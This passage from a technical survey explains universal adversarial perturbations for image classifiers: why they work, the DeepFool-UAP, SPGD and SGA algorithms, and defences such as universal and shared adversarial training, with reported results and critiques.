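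But the patterns could still be related despite their low inner products. If the 150,528 values of two patterns were independent random numbers, their normalised inner product would typically be around 0.003. A value of 0.1 would be far above that, though we can't tell from the upper limit alone how close the pairs came to it. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues say that the five patterns look similar. An inner product compares values at the same position, so it can miss a texture that appears in both patterns but is shifted by a few pixels.

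### Training the network on its own perturbations

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues also tried training on the perturbations as a defence. They computed ten universal perturbations for VGG-F and trained the network for five more passes over its training images. They left each image clean with 50% probability. Otherwise, they added one of the ten perturbations at random, scaled to the smallest size that would fool the network on that image. Adding the perturbations at full size had led to more overfitting.

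They then computed a new universal perturbation for the retrained network. This is a fair test of the defence because an attacker could do the same. Testing with the ten old patterns would show only that the network had learned to cope with those. The fooling ratio fell from 93.7% to 76.2%, and the error rate on clean images rose slightly. Further rounds brought no more improvement. A second, with ten new patterns and five more passes, gave 80.0%, and a third, included in the conference poster by Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, gave 79%.

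The poster links this failure to the diversity of universal perturbations. This is plausible, since a network can learn to resist ten patterns and still be fooled by others that point in different directions, but the experiment did not test this explanation separately. The retraining was also short and used patterns barely large enough to fool the network.

A later defence does much better by changing the perturbation throughout training. Shafahi and colleagues update δ after every small batch of images, so the network never trains on a fixed set of patterns. They trained AlexNet, an older ImageNet network, for 90 passes over the data. Under a universal attack with an ℓ∞ budget of 10, its accuracy was 42.0%, compared with 3.9% for an ordinarily trained AlexNet. The defence lowered accuracy on clean images from 56.4% to 49.5%. The longer training may account for part of the advantage over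 the VGG-F experiment, but the result shows that training can reduce a network's weakness to universal perturbations.

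## Why one pattern works on images it was not computed from

A DeepFool step computed for one photograph helps fool the network on another only if both need similar changes to be misclassified. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues argue that universal perturbations work because the network's decision boundaries face in related directions near different images. They start by considering how large a pattern would have to be if those directions were unrelated.

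### The length of a random pattern

In a space of d dimensions, a random vector of length L has a component of only about L/√d along any direction fixed beforehand. It therefore needs a length of roughly √d‖r‖ to carry an image across a boundary at distance ‖r‖. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016) studied this relation in detail in *Robustness of classifiers*. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues put this length at about 20,000 for most ImageNet photographs. Using DeepFool's average change on CaffeNet, about 135, as ‖r‖ gives about 52,000, but the relation holds only up to a constant factor.

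The boundaries near different images must have related orientations. If the orientations were unrelated, the best universal perturbation would need to be about as long as a random one, but a shorter one, with a length of 2,000, is enough.

### Boundary normals and their singular values

The shortest change r(x) that alters an image's label meets the boundary at a right angle, so it gives the direction of the boundary's normal there. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed r(x) for n validation images, scaled each one to length 1 and made them the columns of a matrix:

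$$N = \left[\frac{r(x_1)}{\|r(x_1)\|_2}\ \cdots\ \frac{r(x_n)}{\|r(x_n)\|_2}\right]$$

The singular values of N measure how far the columns share directions. Take the direction along which the columns have the largest total squared component. The square root of that total is the first singular value. The second comes from the best direction perpendicular to the first, and so on. Three vectors of length 1 (to rounding) show the range:

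| Columns | Singular values |
|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0), (0, 0, 1) | 1, 1, 1 |
| (1, 0, 0), (0.98, 0.2, 0), (0.98, 0, 0.2) | 1.72, 0.20, 0.12 |
| (1, 0, 0) three times | 1.73, 0, 0 |

Suppose each vector points to a boundary one unit away. With perpendicular normals, the shortest pattern that reaches all three boundaries is (1, 1, 1), which has length 1.73. With the nearly parallel normals in the second row, a pattern of length 1.02 in their average direction crosses all three.

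However, singular values do not depend on the signs of the normals. If we replace (0.98, 0.2, 0) with (−0.98, −0.2, 0), the singular values stay the same, but the shortest pattern that reaches all three boundaries now has a length of about 10. Normals that lie along the same line help a universal perturbation only if they also point the same way.

On CaffeNet, the singular values of N fell quickly, whereas those of a matrix of random unit vectors fell slowly. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues conclude that a subspace with far fewer dimensions than the image space contains most of the normals. One weakness is that r(x) is exactly normal to the boundary only if it is the shortest change that reaches the boundary, and DeepFool often finds a longer one.

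### The test on CaffeNet

To test the idea, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues picked a random vector from the span of the first 100 singular vectors and scaled it to a length of 2,000. It fooled the network on nearly 38% of the images not used to compute the singular vectors. A random vector of the same length from the whole image space fooled it on 10%, and the pattern from DeepFool-UAP fooled it on 85%.

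A rough calculation shows why the subspace helps. Within 100 dimensions, a random vector of length 2,000 has a component of about 200 along any given normal, which is more than the average distance of 135 to the boundary. In the whole space, the component is only about 5. But the vector points away from the boundary as often as towards it, so we should expect a fooling rate well below 100%.

The test supports the claim that directions found on some images matter for others, which would also explain why patterns computed from fairly few images work on new ones. It doesn't explain the gap between 38% and 85%, which Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues attribute to the algorithm looking for an especially good direction in the subspace instead of a random one. That is plausible, but the test doesn't establish that the computed pattern lies in those 100 dimensions. They say only that universal perturbations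 exist "partly" because of the subspace. The test also doesn't show why a trained network's normals should be related.

Adding up the single-image changes for all of X also gave a much weaker pattern of the same length. Opposite changes cancel in such a sum, whereas DeepFool-UAP computes each new step from images with the current pattern already added.

### Dominant labels

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues also graphed how the pattern changes GoogLeNet's labels. Each class is a point, and an arrow runs from class i to class j if the pattern moved most images of class i to label j. The graph fell into separate parts, and in each part nearly all arrows led to a single class. These few classes are the dominant labels. DeepFool-UAP does not target any particular label, since each step goes to the nearest boundary.

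"Universal adversarial perturbations" suggests that dominant labels occupy large regions of the image space, so adding a fixed perturbation to an image is likely to move it into one of them. The paper does not measure the size of these regions. Related normals to the decision boundaries don't by themselves predict dominant labels, because two boundaries can have the same normal direction but different classes on the far side.

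### Curved boundaries

Much the same group soon decided that the shared normals were not a sufficient explanation. In *Analysis of universal adversarial perturbations* (2017), Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues proved one theorem for flat boundaries and another for curved ones.

The flat theorem places every image at distance 1 from its boundary, with all normals in a subspace of m dimensions. There is then a vector v, no longer than

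$$\frac{\sqrt{e\,m}}{\tau}$$

that changes the label of all but a share τ of the images when we either add or subtract it (e is Euler's number, about 2.718). The choice of sign matters. On a linear classifier with two equally common classes, one fixed vector can fool only half the images, because the other half need its opposite.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues report that m is typically larger than the number of classes for deep networks. With m = 1,000 and τ = 0.2, the flat theorem's limit is about 260 times the distance to the boundary. A random vector needs to be roughly 388 times that distance, while the ℓ2 budget of 2,000 is about 15 times the average distance on CaffeNet. The theorem therefore allows for small universal perturbations, but its limit is far too large to guarantee them.

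If a decision boundary curves around an image, a perturbation can reach it without pointing toward the nearest boundary point. Suppose that point lies one unit above the image. Moving sideways never reaches a flat boundary, but if the boundary bends around the image in a circle of radius 5, moving three units left or right reaches it. This kind of bending is called positive curvature. By the second theorem, if the boundaries near most images curve this way along most directions of a shared subspace, then small universal perturbations exist, and random vectors from that subspace are likely to be among them.

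The group tested this on LeNet with the small photographs of CIFAR-10. Using 100 training images, they averaged the second derivatives that describe the boundary's curvature and kept the most positively curved directions. Random vectors from this subspace fooled nearly 85% of validation images, about as many as a pattern from DeepFool-UAP. (The match with the CaffeNet figure is a coincidence.) Random vectors from the subspace of normals fooled fewer.

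This direct comparison of the two explanations supports curvature, but only on one small network. For CaffeNet, the paper has only cross-sections of the decision boundary. In these, the boundary was strongly curved along patterns from DeepFool-UAP, although the algorithm doesn't search for curvature, and nearly flat along random directions. The theory also explains why a network has so many different universal perturbations, and therefore why retraining on ten of them gave only limited protection.

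### Directions that early layers amplify

Khrulkov and Oseledets (2017), in *Art of singular vectors and universal adversarial perturbations*, leave decision boundaries out of the calculation altogether. They look for a pattern that disturbs one hidden layer as much as possible. If f(x) is the layer's output and J(x) its Jacobian, the table of slopes of every output with respect to every pixel value, then for a small δ

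$$f(x+\delta)-f(x)\approx J(x)\,\delta$$

They stack the Jacobians of 64 images into one tall matrix and find the δ within the ℓ∞ budget that this matrix stretches most. The amount of stretching is a generalised singular value. With a budget of 10, the best patterns fooled 60% of the 50,000 validation images on VGG-19, 52% on VGG-16 and 44% on ResNet-50. The VGG-19 results by layer were:

| Layer of VGG-19 | Singular value | Fooling ratio |
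|---|---|---|
| Second pooling layer | 785 | 60% |
| First convolution after it | 1,275 | 33% |
| Second convolution after it | 1,601 | 50% |
| Third convolution after it | 3,064 | 52% |

The layer with the smallest singular value gave the best pattern, so the size of the disturbance poorly predicts how many labels change. Layers near the input generally worked better than those near the end. The patterns look like dense edges, and Khrulkov and Oseledets suspect that they disrupt edge detection, on which all later layers depend.

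This may explain why the normals are related. Every photograph passes through the same early filters, so a direction they amplify for one photograph may well be amplified for another. It would also explain transfer, since different networks learn similar edge detectors. The VGG-19 pattern fooled VGG-16 on 60% of images, more than VGG-16's own pattern did. But on VGG-19, 60% is well below the 77.8% that DeepFool-UAP reached with far more images, so disrupting early layers may be only part of what a good pattern does.

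### The pattern as a feature, the image as noise

Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding Adversarial Examples from the Mutual Influence of Images and Perturbations*, compare all of the network's class scores for the image alone, the pattern alone and the two added together. A high correlation between one part's scores and the sum's scores means that this part dominates. They first checked the measure on 1,000 pairs of photographs, adding the two in each pair together. VGG-19 gave 445 of the sums the label of one of their two photographs, and in 96% of those cases it was the label of the photograph with the higher correlation.

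Zhang and colleagues then added a universal perturbation that targets the class "sea lion" to a photograph. The scores for the sum correlated strongly with those for the pattern and hardly at all with those for the photograph. Random noise with a standard deviation of about 25 brightness levels, much larger than the pattern's budget of 10, had left the correlation with the photograph's scores at 0.91. They conclude that the pattern contains features of its own and the images act as noise. With perturbations made for a single image, the photograph still dominated the scores, even though its label changed. If images act only as noise, it should be possible to compute the pattern from substitute photographs, and this worked for targeted patterns.

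This account helps explain dominant labels, because a pattern with strong features of one class would pull images of many classes towards that class, regardless of the size of its region. But the evidence is weaker for non-targeted patterns, such as those DeepFool-UAP computes, because they dominated the photograph less clearly. A correlation also doesn't explain why such a faint pattern produces such strong scores. Jetley, Lord and Torr (2018) connect the two accounts in *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?* They argue that positively curved directions common to many images imply universal perturbations, and that networks respond to such directions as they do to features of a class.

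The features must also be largely specific to one network. When Zhang and colleagues added the sea-lion pattern computed for VGG-16 to images and gave them to AlexNet, 53.7% of AlexNet's labels changed, but it classified only 0.03% of the images as sea lions. VGG-19, whose architecture is very similar to VGG-16's, classified 13.7% as sea lions. The pattern seems to affect unrelated networks through a general disturbance, as in Khrulkov and Oseledets's explanation, rather than through the features of the target class.

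Park, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *On Distinctive Properties of Universal Perturbations*, examined targeted patterns on ten groups of ImageNet classes. They cut 64 random patches from a pattern and tested each alone. The most effective patches also looked most like the target, such as a bird's head. When they shifted perturbations sideways and up, the success rate of single-image ones fell to chance (10%) beyond eight pixels, but universal ones kept some of their effect. Both results are consistent with a universal pattern that contains recognisable features. A subspace of fixed directions doesn't predict the second result unless it also contains the shifted copies, because shifting a pattern usually turns it into a very different vector.

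Universal perturbations contain some features that help to classify real photographs, but far fewer than single-image perturbations do. In another experiment, Park and colleagues added a perturbation towards a random class to each training image, relabelled the image as that class and trained a new network on the result. Only the perturbations carried information about the new labels. The network classified 74.5% of ordinary test images correctly after training with single-image perturbations, but only 23.2% after training with universal ones. Having to work on many images at once seems to exclude most of the useful features, since accuracy had already fallen to 34.3% when each perturbation had to work on 16 images.

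### An experiment that changes the network

While all these studies examine networks as they are, Barsbey, Şimşekli and colleagues (2025) changed the suspected cause in *On the Interaction of Compressibility and Adversarial Robustness*. They trained one series of fully connected networks on CIFAR-10 so that a few neurons in each layer held a growing share of the total weight, while the overall size of the weights stayed fixed. In another series, they increased the overall size without concentrating it. Both changes made the networks easier to fool with single-image attacks, but only concentration also made them more vulnerable to universal perturbations. They found the same on a ResNet-18. Conversely, training against universal perturbations made the dominant weights more even.

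This result is the best evidence that a few shared, sensitive directions help cause the weakness rather than merely accompany it. It agrees most closely with Khrulkov and Oseledets, because the theory behind the experiment concerns how strongly layers stretch a change. It doesn't rule out curvature, which the experiment neither controlled nor measured. The question remains open, and *On Adversarial Vulnerability of Vision-Language Models* (2026) still lists shared normals, local linearity and large singular values as explanations of why small changes fool networks.

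## Stochastic projected gradient ascent (SPGD)

Stochastic projected gradient ascent (SPGD) averages gradients over many images, whereas DeepFool-UAP computes each step for a single image. If the images share sensitive directions, averaging can help find them, because gradient components common to the images add up while those peculiar to one image tend to cancel.

### The average loss as the objective

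Shafahi and colleagues replace the search for decision boundaries with one maximisation problem over the N images in X:

$$\max_{\delta}\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} l(x_i+\delta) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \|\delta\|_p\le\varepsilon$$

Here l is the loss used to train the network, normally cross-entropy. A pattern with a high average loss makes the correct labels improbable, so it should also change many of the network's predictions. The optimization problem has no target fooling ratio. The algorithm makes a fixed number of passes over X and returns the final pattern, so it cannot loop forever as DeepFool-UAP can.

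Unlike the steps of DeepFool-UAP, this objective also includes the losses on images that δ already fools. A step that makes the classifier label those images correctly again lowers their losses, which counts against that step.

Computing the gradient over all of X before every step would be slow, so SPGD estimates it from a small batch B and then moves δ by a sign step:

$$g=\frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{x_i\in B}\nabla_\delta\, l(x_i+\delta), \qquad \delta\leftarrow P\big(\delta+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(g)\big)$$

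Each pixel value moves by the step size α, and P is again the projection. When the limit applies to each value separately, moving all values by the same distance raises the loss fastest, as in the ℓ∞ version of DeepFool.

The following table shows one update for a pattern with three pixel values, a batch of two images, a budget of 10 and a step size of 1.

| | Value 1 | Value 2 | Value 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
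| Current δ | 10 | −4 | 3 |
| Slope of the loss for image A | 0.03 | 0.02 | −0.01 |
| Slope of the loss for image B | 0.01 | −0.06 | −0.01 |
| Average slope | 0.02 | −0.02 | −0.01 |
| δ after the sign step | 11 | −5 | 2 |
| δ after clipping | 10 | −5 | 2 |

The two images' slopes have opposite signs for the second value, which moves down because B's slope is steeper. To a first approximation, the update raises B's loss by 0.07 and lowers A's by 0.01, so the average rises by 0.03. An update can therefore make δ slightly worse for one image while improving it overall.

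### Why one image can dominate the average

Cross-entropy, −log q, has no upper limit as q, the probability of the correct label, approaches zero. Shafahi and colleagues point out that in the worst case a pattern could maximise the average by misclassifying a single image with an enormous loss. Strictly, the loss can't become infinite within a budget, because a fixed network gives finite scores to every allowed image. It can still become large enough to rank patterns wrongly, as these two show:

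| Pattern | Losses on five images | Images misclassified | Average loss | Average with losses capped at 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| U | 40, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 1 | 8.08 | 1.88 |
| V | 7, 7, 7, 7, 0.1 | 4 | 5.62 | 5.62 |

A loss of 0.1 means the correct label has a probability of about 90%. At a loss of 7, its probability is 0.09%, which cannot be the highest among 1,000 classes. V is clearly the better pattern, but U has the higher plain average loss.

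The remedy is to clip the loss:

$$\hat l(x_i+\delta)=\min\{\,l(x_i+\delta),\ \beta\,\}$$

With β = 9, U's largest loss counts as 9 instead of 40, and V comes out ahead.

Clipping also changes the gradient. The slope of cross-entropy with respect to the correct label's score has size 1 − q, where q is the correct label's probability. The slope is 0.01 for an image whose correct label has 99% probability and 0.99 for one whose correct label has 1%. Other things being equal, the second image, which δ already fools, contributes 99 times as much to the gradient as the first. Once an image's loss exceeds β, its slope becomes zero, and it stops contributing to the batch gradient unless later steps bring its loss back below β. A loss of 9 corresponds to a correct-label probability of about 0.012%, so clipping at that level removes only images that δ fools by a very wide margin.

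To test the effect of clipping, Shafahi and colleagues attacked Inception-v3, an ImageNet network, using five random subsets of training images. The attack was more successful with β = 9 than without clipping. They report this result only in a graph.

Clipping the loss at 9 only partly solves the problem. A pattern with losses of 9, 9, 9, 0.1 and 0.1 has an average of 5.44, while one with a loss of 2 on all five images has an average of 2. At a loss of 2, the correct label has a probability of 13.5%, which is usually too low to be the model's top prediction, so the second pattern probably fools more images despite its lower average. *Defending Against Universal Perturbations With Shared Adversarial Training* (Mummadi, Brox and Metzen, 2018) uses a much lower cap of −log 0.2, or about 1.61. With that cap, the averages become 1.01 and 1.61, so the second pattern ranks higher.

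Their cap has the opposite drawback. With ten classes, an image is still classified correctly if the correct label has a probability of 20% and the other nine have about 9% each, yet the attack gains nothing by lowering that 20% further. To guarantee that every capped image is misclassified, the cap has to be at least the natural logarithm of the number of classes, which is 2.3 for ten classes and 6.9 for ImageNet's 1,000. A cap of 9 is therefore high enough for ImageNet.

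### Origins of the method

Researchers developed SPGD mainly to defend networks, because a defence that trains on universal perturbations needs a fast way to compute them. An early version was an attack on semantic segmentation, the task of giving every pixel of an image a class label. In *Universal Adversarial Perturbations Against Semantic Image Segmentation*, Metzen, Kumar and colleagues (2017) averaged the gradient over all their training images, took a step using only its sign, and clipped the result. Their steps lowered the loss for a chosen output, such as a street scene without pedestrians, instead of raising the loss for the correct one.

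They also used an early form of loss clipping, in which a pixel's loss was set to zero once the network predicted the desired class there with more than 75% confidence. They did this because different output pixels can push the perturbation in opposite directions. They noted that this competition does not arise when attacking a classifier, since an image has only one label. This is true only when the perturbation is made for a single image. A universal perturbation must work on many images, and Mummadi and colleagues later gave competition between images as their reason for capping the loss.

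The version with small batches appeared in three papers on defences in late 2018. In September, *Playing the Game of Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (Pérolat, Malinowski and colleagues, 2018) presented a close variant of SPGD that takes the sign of each image's gradient, then averages the signs. Suppose the slopes of the loss for one pixel value are 0.8, −0.1, −0.1 and −0.1 on four images. SPGD takes the sign of the average, 0.125, and moves the value up by a full step. The average of the four signs is −0.5, so the other rule moves the value down by half a step. Averaging the signs prevents one image with a steep slope from deciding the direction, but it can also lower the average loss.

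Shafahi and colleagues followed in November with an attack that uses the sign of the average gradient and the clipped loss. In December, Mummadi and colleagues presented essentially the same attack, which they call stochastic PGD or S-PGD. Projected gradient descent (PGD) is the standard name for repeated sign steps with projection on a single image. Liu and colleagues use the name SPGD and credit Shafahi and colleagues with first combining stochastic gradients with PGD for universal perturbations, overlooking the September paper.

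### Speed and strength against DeepFool-UAP

Shafahi and colleagues compared SPGD with DeepFool-UAP on ImageNet, using the same 5,000 training images, 10 passes over them and an ℓ∞ budget of 10 for both methods. They ran the original DeepFool-UAP code with its suggested settings and set the step size for SPGD to 1. Inception-V1 is another name for GoogLeNet.

| | Inception-V1 | VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|
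| Validation accuracy without a perturbation | 69.7% | 70.9% |
| Accuracy with DeepFool-UAP | 40.7% | 36.0% |
| Accuracy with SPGD | 19.8% | 22.5% |
| Time for DeepFool-UAP | 9,856 s | 6,076 s |
| Time for SPGD | 482 s | 953 s |

SPGD was about 20 times as fast as DeepFool-UAP on Inception-V1 and 6 times as fast on VGG-16. The paper's headline figure of 13 is the average of only these two ratios, which differ widely. Part of the gain comes from batching, since DeepFool handles one image at a time while SPGD processes a whole batch in parallel. DeepFool also needs the gradients of several class scores in each round, while SPGD needs one gradient of the loss per image. A version of DeepFool-UAP that processed images in parallel might narrow the gap.

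The perturbations also worked on new images. On VGG-16, accuracy with SPGD was 23.1% on the training images and 22.5% on the validation images. SPGD also reduced ImageNet validation accuracy from 76.8% to 16.4% for ResNet-152 and from 78% to 20.1% for Inception-v3.

The DeepFool-UAP runs in this comparison were probably weaker than the original ones. If Inception-V1 classified 40.7% of images correctly with the pattern added, and had misclassified few of those without it, then the pattern changed at most about 60% of labels. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues reported a fooling ratio of 78.9% on the same architecture with twice as many images. The same reasoning gives at most about 64% for VGG-16, compared with the 78.3% they reported. The accuracy figures may therefore exaggerate SPGD's lead.

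A later comparison used a stronger baseline. Liu and colleagues computed patterns with both methods from 10,000 images. For SPGD they made 20 passes in batches of 250, or 800 updates in all, with β = 9. The white-box fooling ratios on the validation images were:

| Network | DeepFool-UAP | SPGD |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 86.5% | 96.0% |
| GoogLeNet | 74.5% | 90.7% |
| VGG-16 | 76.7% | 93.5% |
| VGG-19 | 77.8% | 92.9% |
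| ResNet-152 | 79.4% | 90.8% |

Here DeepFool-UAP came within five points of its original results on the four networks that both studies tested, and SPGD still did better on all five networks, by an average of nearly 14 points. Liu and colleagues had no reason to favour SPGD, which was the main baseline for their own method. SPGD therefore seems to produce stronger perturbations, but the evidence that it is faster rests on the two timings by Shafahi and colleagues.

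On smaller images, SPGD reduced accuracy more than DeepFool-UAP did, though the margin varied. On CIFAR-10, with a budget of 8, the remaining accuracy was 20.0% for DeepFool-UAP and 13.9% for SPGD. On MNIST, with a budget of 76.5, it was 24.9% for DeepFool-UAP and 5.7% for SPGD.

### How much the choice of step matters

The sign step is one of several ways to use the batch gradient. Shafahi and colleagues compared four on a WideResNet for CIFAR-10, with 5,000 training images, batches of 128 and a budget of 8. The network's test accuracy was 95.2% without a perturbation.

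| Update rule | What it adds to δ | Accuracy left |
|---|---|---|
| Plain stochastic gradient | the batch gradient itself | 42.6% |
| Momentum | a running sum of recent gradients | 13.1% |
| Adam | recent gradients, rescaled separately for each pixel value | 13.3% |
| Sign step | the same amount for every pixel value | 13.8% |

The plain gradient rule also produced a noisy pattern, whereas the patterns from Adam and the sign step had clear geometric shapes and checkerboards.

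All four rules used a learning rate or step size of 1, which may explain why the plain gradient did poorly. The gradient for each pixel is small, so adding it at this rate barely changes δ, while a sign step always changes it by a whole brightness level. The momentum result supports this explanation, because momentum also uses raw gradients but left the lowest accuracy. With the common setting of 0.9, it builds a steady gradient up to ten times its size. A plain gradient with a larger learning rate might have done as well.

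Differences of less than a point among the other three rules are weak evidence about which is best. Xu and Singh (2022), in *Robust Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, also found small differences in a harder task, which was to make ImageNet patterns that still work after being slightly rotated, shifted or rescaled. They measured the share of random transformations after which a pattern fooled more than 60% of images. Gradient steps with momentum scored 63.1%, Adam 59.7% and three other optimisers between 58.3% and 62.3%. Repeated runs with momentum had a standard deviation of 8.6 points, larger than the 4.8-point gap between the best and worst optimisers.

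### The claim of convergence guarantees

Shafahi and colleagues say one advantage of SPGD over DeepFool-UAP is that stochastic gradient methods have convergence guarantees when the learning rate decreases, while DeepFool-UAP's outer loop has none. However, these guarantees do not cover SPGD as they ran it.

First, their ImageNet runs used a fixed step size of 1. If δ starts at zero and the budget is 10, every value in δ stays a whole number from −10 to 10. A value whose best setting is 3.4 cannot settle there and may keep moving between 3 and 4.

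Sign steps create a deeper problem. The standard theory relies on the batch gradient being right on average, so that errors in single batches even out, but its sign may not be right on average. Suppose the loss on four images has slopes of 0.8, −0.1, −0.1 and −0.1 with respect to one pixel value. Raising the value increases the average loss, but if each batch contains one of these images at random, SPGD lowers the value three times out of four. Smaller steps only slow the movement in the wrong direction. Larger batches make such errors rarer, and SGA tries to stop the sign steps of small batches from cancelling each other.

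The loss is also not concave in δ, so it can have many peaks. Even plain gradient steps that satisfy the theory's conditions are only guaranteed to approach a point where the loss is locally flat, which may be far below the highest peak. The highest average loss also does not necessarily give the highest fooling ratio, as the examples with capped losses show.

Mummadi and colleagues used shrinking steps when they tested networks. On CIFAR-10, they reduced the step size by 2.5% at each of 200 updates. For a budget of 10, it falls from about 1.0 to about 0.007, which lets the perturbation settle. Their updates still used only the sign of the gradient, so the theory for ordinary gradient steps doesn't apply to them either. The evidence for SPGD is experimental, as it is for DeepFool-UAP.

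### Training against a perturbation that keeps changing

A network can learn to resist universal perturbations only if it is trained on them. Pérolat and colleagues considered it infeasible to compute a new one for every batch, because a universal perturbation took several orders of magnitude longer to compute than a perturbation for one image. Instead, they computed a new one every 5,000 training steps and kept all the earlier ones in the training data. Their method comes from a game theory procedure in which each player responds to everything the opponent has done so far.

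Shafahi and colleagues avoided the cost by never starting again. Their universal adversarial training looks for weights w that keep the average loss low even under the worst pattern:

$$\min_w\ \max_{\|\delta\|_p\le\varepsilon}\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} l(w,\,x_i+\delta)$$

The algorithm keeps one pattern throughout training. For each batch it takes two steps:

1. Add the current δ to the images and change the weights to lower the loss.
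2. Compute the gradient with respect to δ using the new weights, take one sign step to raise the loss, and clip.

The sign step in training has size ε, so a perturbation value can go from zero to its limit in one update. Each batch requires two gradient computations instead of one, which doubles the training time. A faster version avoids the second computation by computing both gradients at once, before the weights change.

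The AlexNet test described earlier also included the low-cost version. Each network faced a new universal perturbation computed for it, with a budget of 10:

| Training | Accuracy on clean images | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 56.4% | 3.9% |
| Universal adversarial training | 49.5% | 42.0% |
| Low-cost version | 48.4% | 28.3% |

The attack lowered the ordinary network's accuracy by 52.5 points and the defended network's by 7.5, but the defence itself had already lowered accuracy on clean images by 6.9 points. The version of the defence that needs less computation did worse on both measures. For ResNet-101, a deeper network, the defence raised accuracy under attack from 7.2% to 74.4%, but the paper doesn't report accuracy on clean images.

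On CIFAR-10, they could compare this defence with standard adversarial training, which computes a separate perturbation for every image by repeated sign steps. Under a universal attack with a budget of 8, a WideResNet had 91.8% accuracy after universal training and 86.1% after standard training. On clean images, the figures were 93.5% and 87.3%, and standard training took about four times as much computation. Against perturbations tailored to each image, however, accuracy was 17.2% after universal training and 45.8% after standard training.

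### Shared adversarial training

Mummadi and colleagues doubted that a single pattern, updated once per batch, could adapt quickly enough to the changing weights. They did not test this, but the AlexNet results give the doubt some support. Accuracy under attack was almost 14 points lower in the low-compute version, where each change to δ is based on weights that are one update out of date.

Shared adversarial training computes new perturbations for every batch but doesn't require them to be universal. It divides the batch into groups of s images and computes one perturbation for each group, taking a few gradient-sign steps to increase the group's average capped loss. The network then trains on the perturbed images. With s = 1, this is standard adversarial training. On CIFAR-10, with batches of 128 and s = 64, each batch has two groups.

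The argument for sharing compares the average losses that different attackers can cause within the same budget:

$$\text{no attack}\ \le\ \text{one pattern for all}\ \le\ \text{one per group}\ \le\ \text{one per image}$$

An attacker who can choose a separate perturbation for each group could still use the same one for all groups, so this freedom never lowers the loss. Training that keeps the loss low against shared perturbations therefore also limits the damage from universal ones. Larger groups make this bound tighter, and less of the training goes toward resisting attacks that no universal perturbation could carry out. The inequalities assume the strongest possible perturbation at each level, which a few sign steps may not find.

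They measured robustness as the smallest ℓ∞ budget at which S-PGD could make a network misclassify 75% of images. On CIFAR-10, an undefended ResNet-20 had an accuracy of 93.3% and a robustness of 14.9. Shared training with s = 64 raised robustness to 22.7 without loss of accuracy, or to 44.1 with accuracy reduced to about 90%. On 200 classes of ImageNet, the robustness of a wide ResNet rose from 8.4 to about 15 with almost no loss of accuracy, and to 25.6 when accuracy fell from 77.6% to 72.7%.

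Standard adversarial training came fairly close to shared training. On the ImageNet subset, one network trained this way had a robustness of 23.9 at an accuracy of 71.8%. On CIFAR-10, the method's robustness was about 5 lower than that of shared training at the same accuracy. This contradicts Pérolat and colleagues, who found that standard adversarial training gave no protection against universal perturbations on CIFAR-10 and linked this to their large budget of 16. The disagreement is hard to resolve because the two groups used different networks and settings.

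The robustness figures are also upper limits, since a better attack could succeed with a smaller budget, and they are noisy. In one series of standard training on CIFAR-10, measured robustness rose from 55.8 to 93.3 and then fell to 63.8 as the training budget rose from 18 to 22 to 26. A difference of 5 between two methods is therefore more convincing if it holds across a whole series of networks than if it appears between only two of them.

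Shared training clearly outperformed two earlier defences on CIFAR-10, the retraining on ten fixed patterns by Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues and the game-theoretic method of Pérolat and colleagues. It took 189 seconds per pass over the data, compared with 3,118 for the retraining and 3,840 for the game-theoretic method. But Mummadi and colleagues used DeepFool-UAP to generate the perturbations for both earlier defences, whereas Pérolat and colleagues had used gradient ascent, so the 3,840 seconds probably overstates the time the game-theoretic method needs.

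Shared training, like universal adversarial training, loses some protection against tailored attacks. In street-scene segmentation, the budget needed to force a chosen output with a universal perturbation was 111.7 after shared training and 62.5 after standard training. With perturbations tailored to each image, it was 5.9 after shared training and 11 after standard training. Mummadi and colleagues suggest that a tailored perturbation can erase edges already in an image, while a universal one can only add new structure because the attacker doesn't know where the edges will be. If so, shared training would mostly teach the network to ignore added structure.

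Xu and Singh tested a related defence a few years later. They trained a VGG-16 for CIFAR-10 on perturbations computed for whole batches and designed to survive transformations such as rotation and shifting. The network was 90.1% accurate on clean images, compared with 83.5% after standard adversarial training, and took 12 minutes to train instead of 48. Only 0.4% of randomly transformed attack patterns still worked against it, compared with 0.2% after standard adversarial training.

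This agrees with the earlier results that training on shared perturbations reduces accuracy less than training on tailored ones. However, the measure is lenient on the networks, because a pattern counts as working only if it fools more than 60% of images. Xu and Singh call the experiment preliminary, and they did not attack networks trained by the methods of Shafahi and colleagues or Mummadi and colleagues.

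## Stochastic gradient aggregation (SGA)

Because SPGD takes a sign step after every batch, a tiny gradient in one batch can undo the effect of a large gradient in another. Stochastic gradient aggregation (SGA) adds up the gradients of many small batches before taking a sign step.

### How sign steps cancel

Liu and colleagues illustrate the problem with four pixel values and two successive batches. Movements in this table are in multiples of the step size:

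| | Value 1 | Value 2 | Value 3 | Value 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient of batch 1 | −0.01 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.70 |
| Gradient of batch 2 | 1.00 | 0.02 | 0.30 | −0.01 |
| Movement after two separate sign steps | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Sum of the gradients | 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.35 | 0.69 |
| Movement after one sign step on the sum | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Values 1 and 4 have the steepest slopes, but the two separate steps leave them unchanged because each also has a slope of −0.01 in the other batch, and taking signs gives that slope the same weight as the steep one. The summed slopes are positive for all four values, so a single step based on the sum raises them all. If the slopes stayed constant and the step size were 1, the two separate steps would raise the combined loss of the batches by 0.94, and the single step would raise it by 2.15.

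Liu and colleagues call this "gradient vanishing", a term that normally refers to gradients shrinking towards zero as they pass back through a network's many layers. Here the gradients are large, but their effects on δ cancel.

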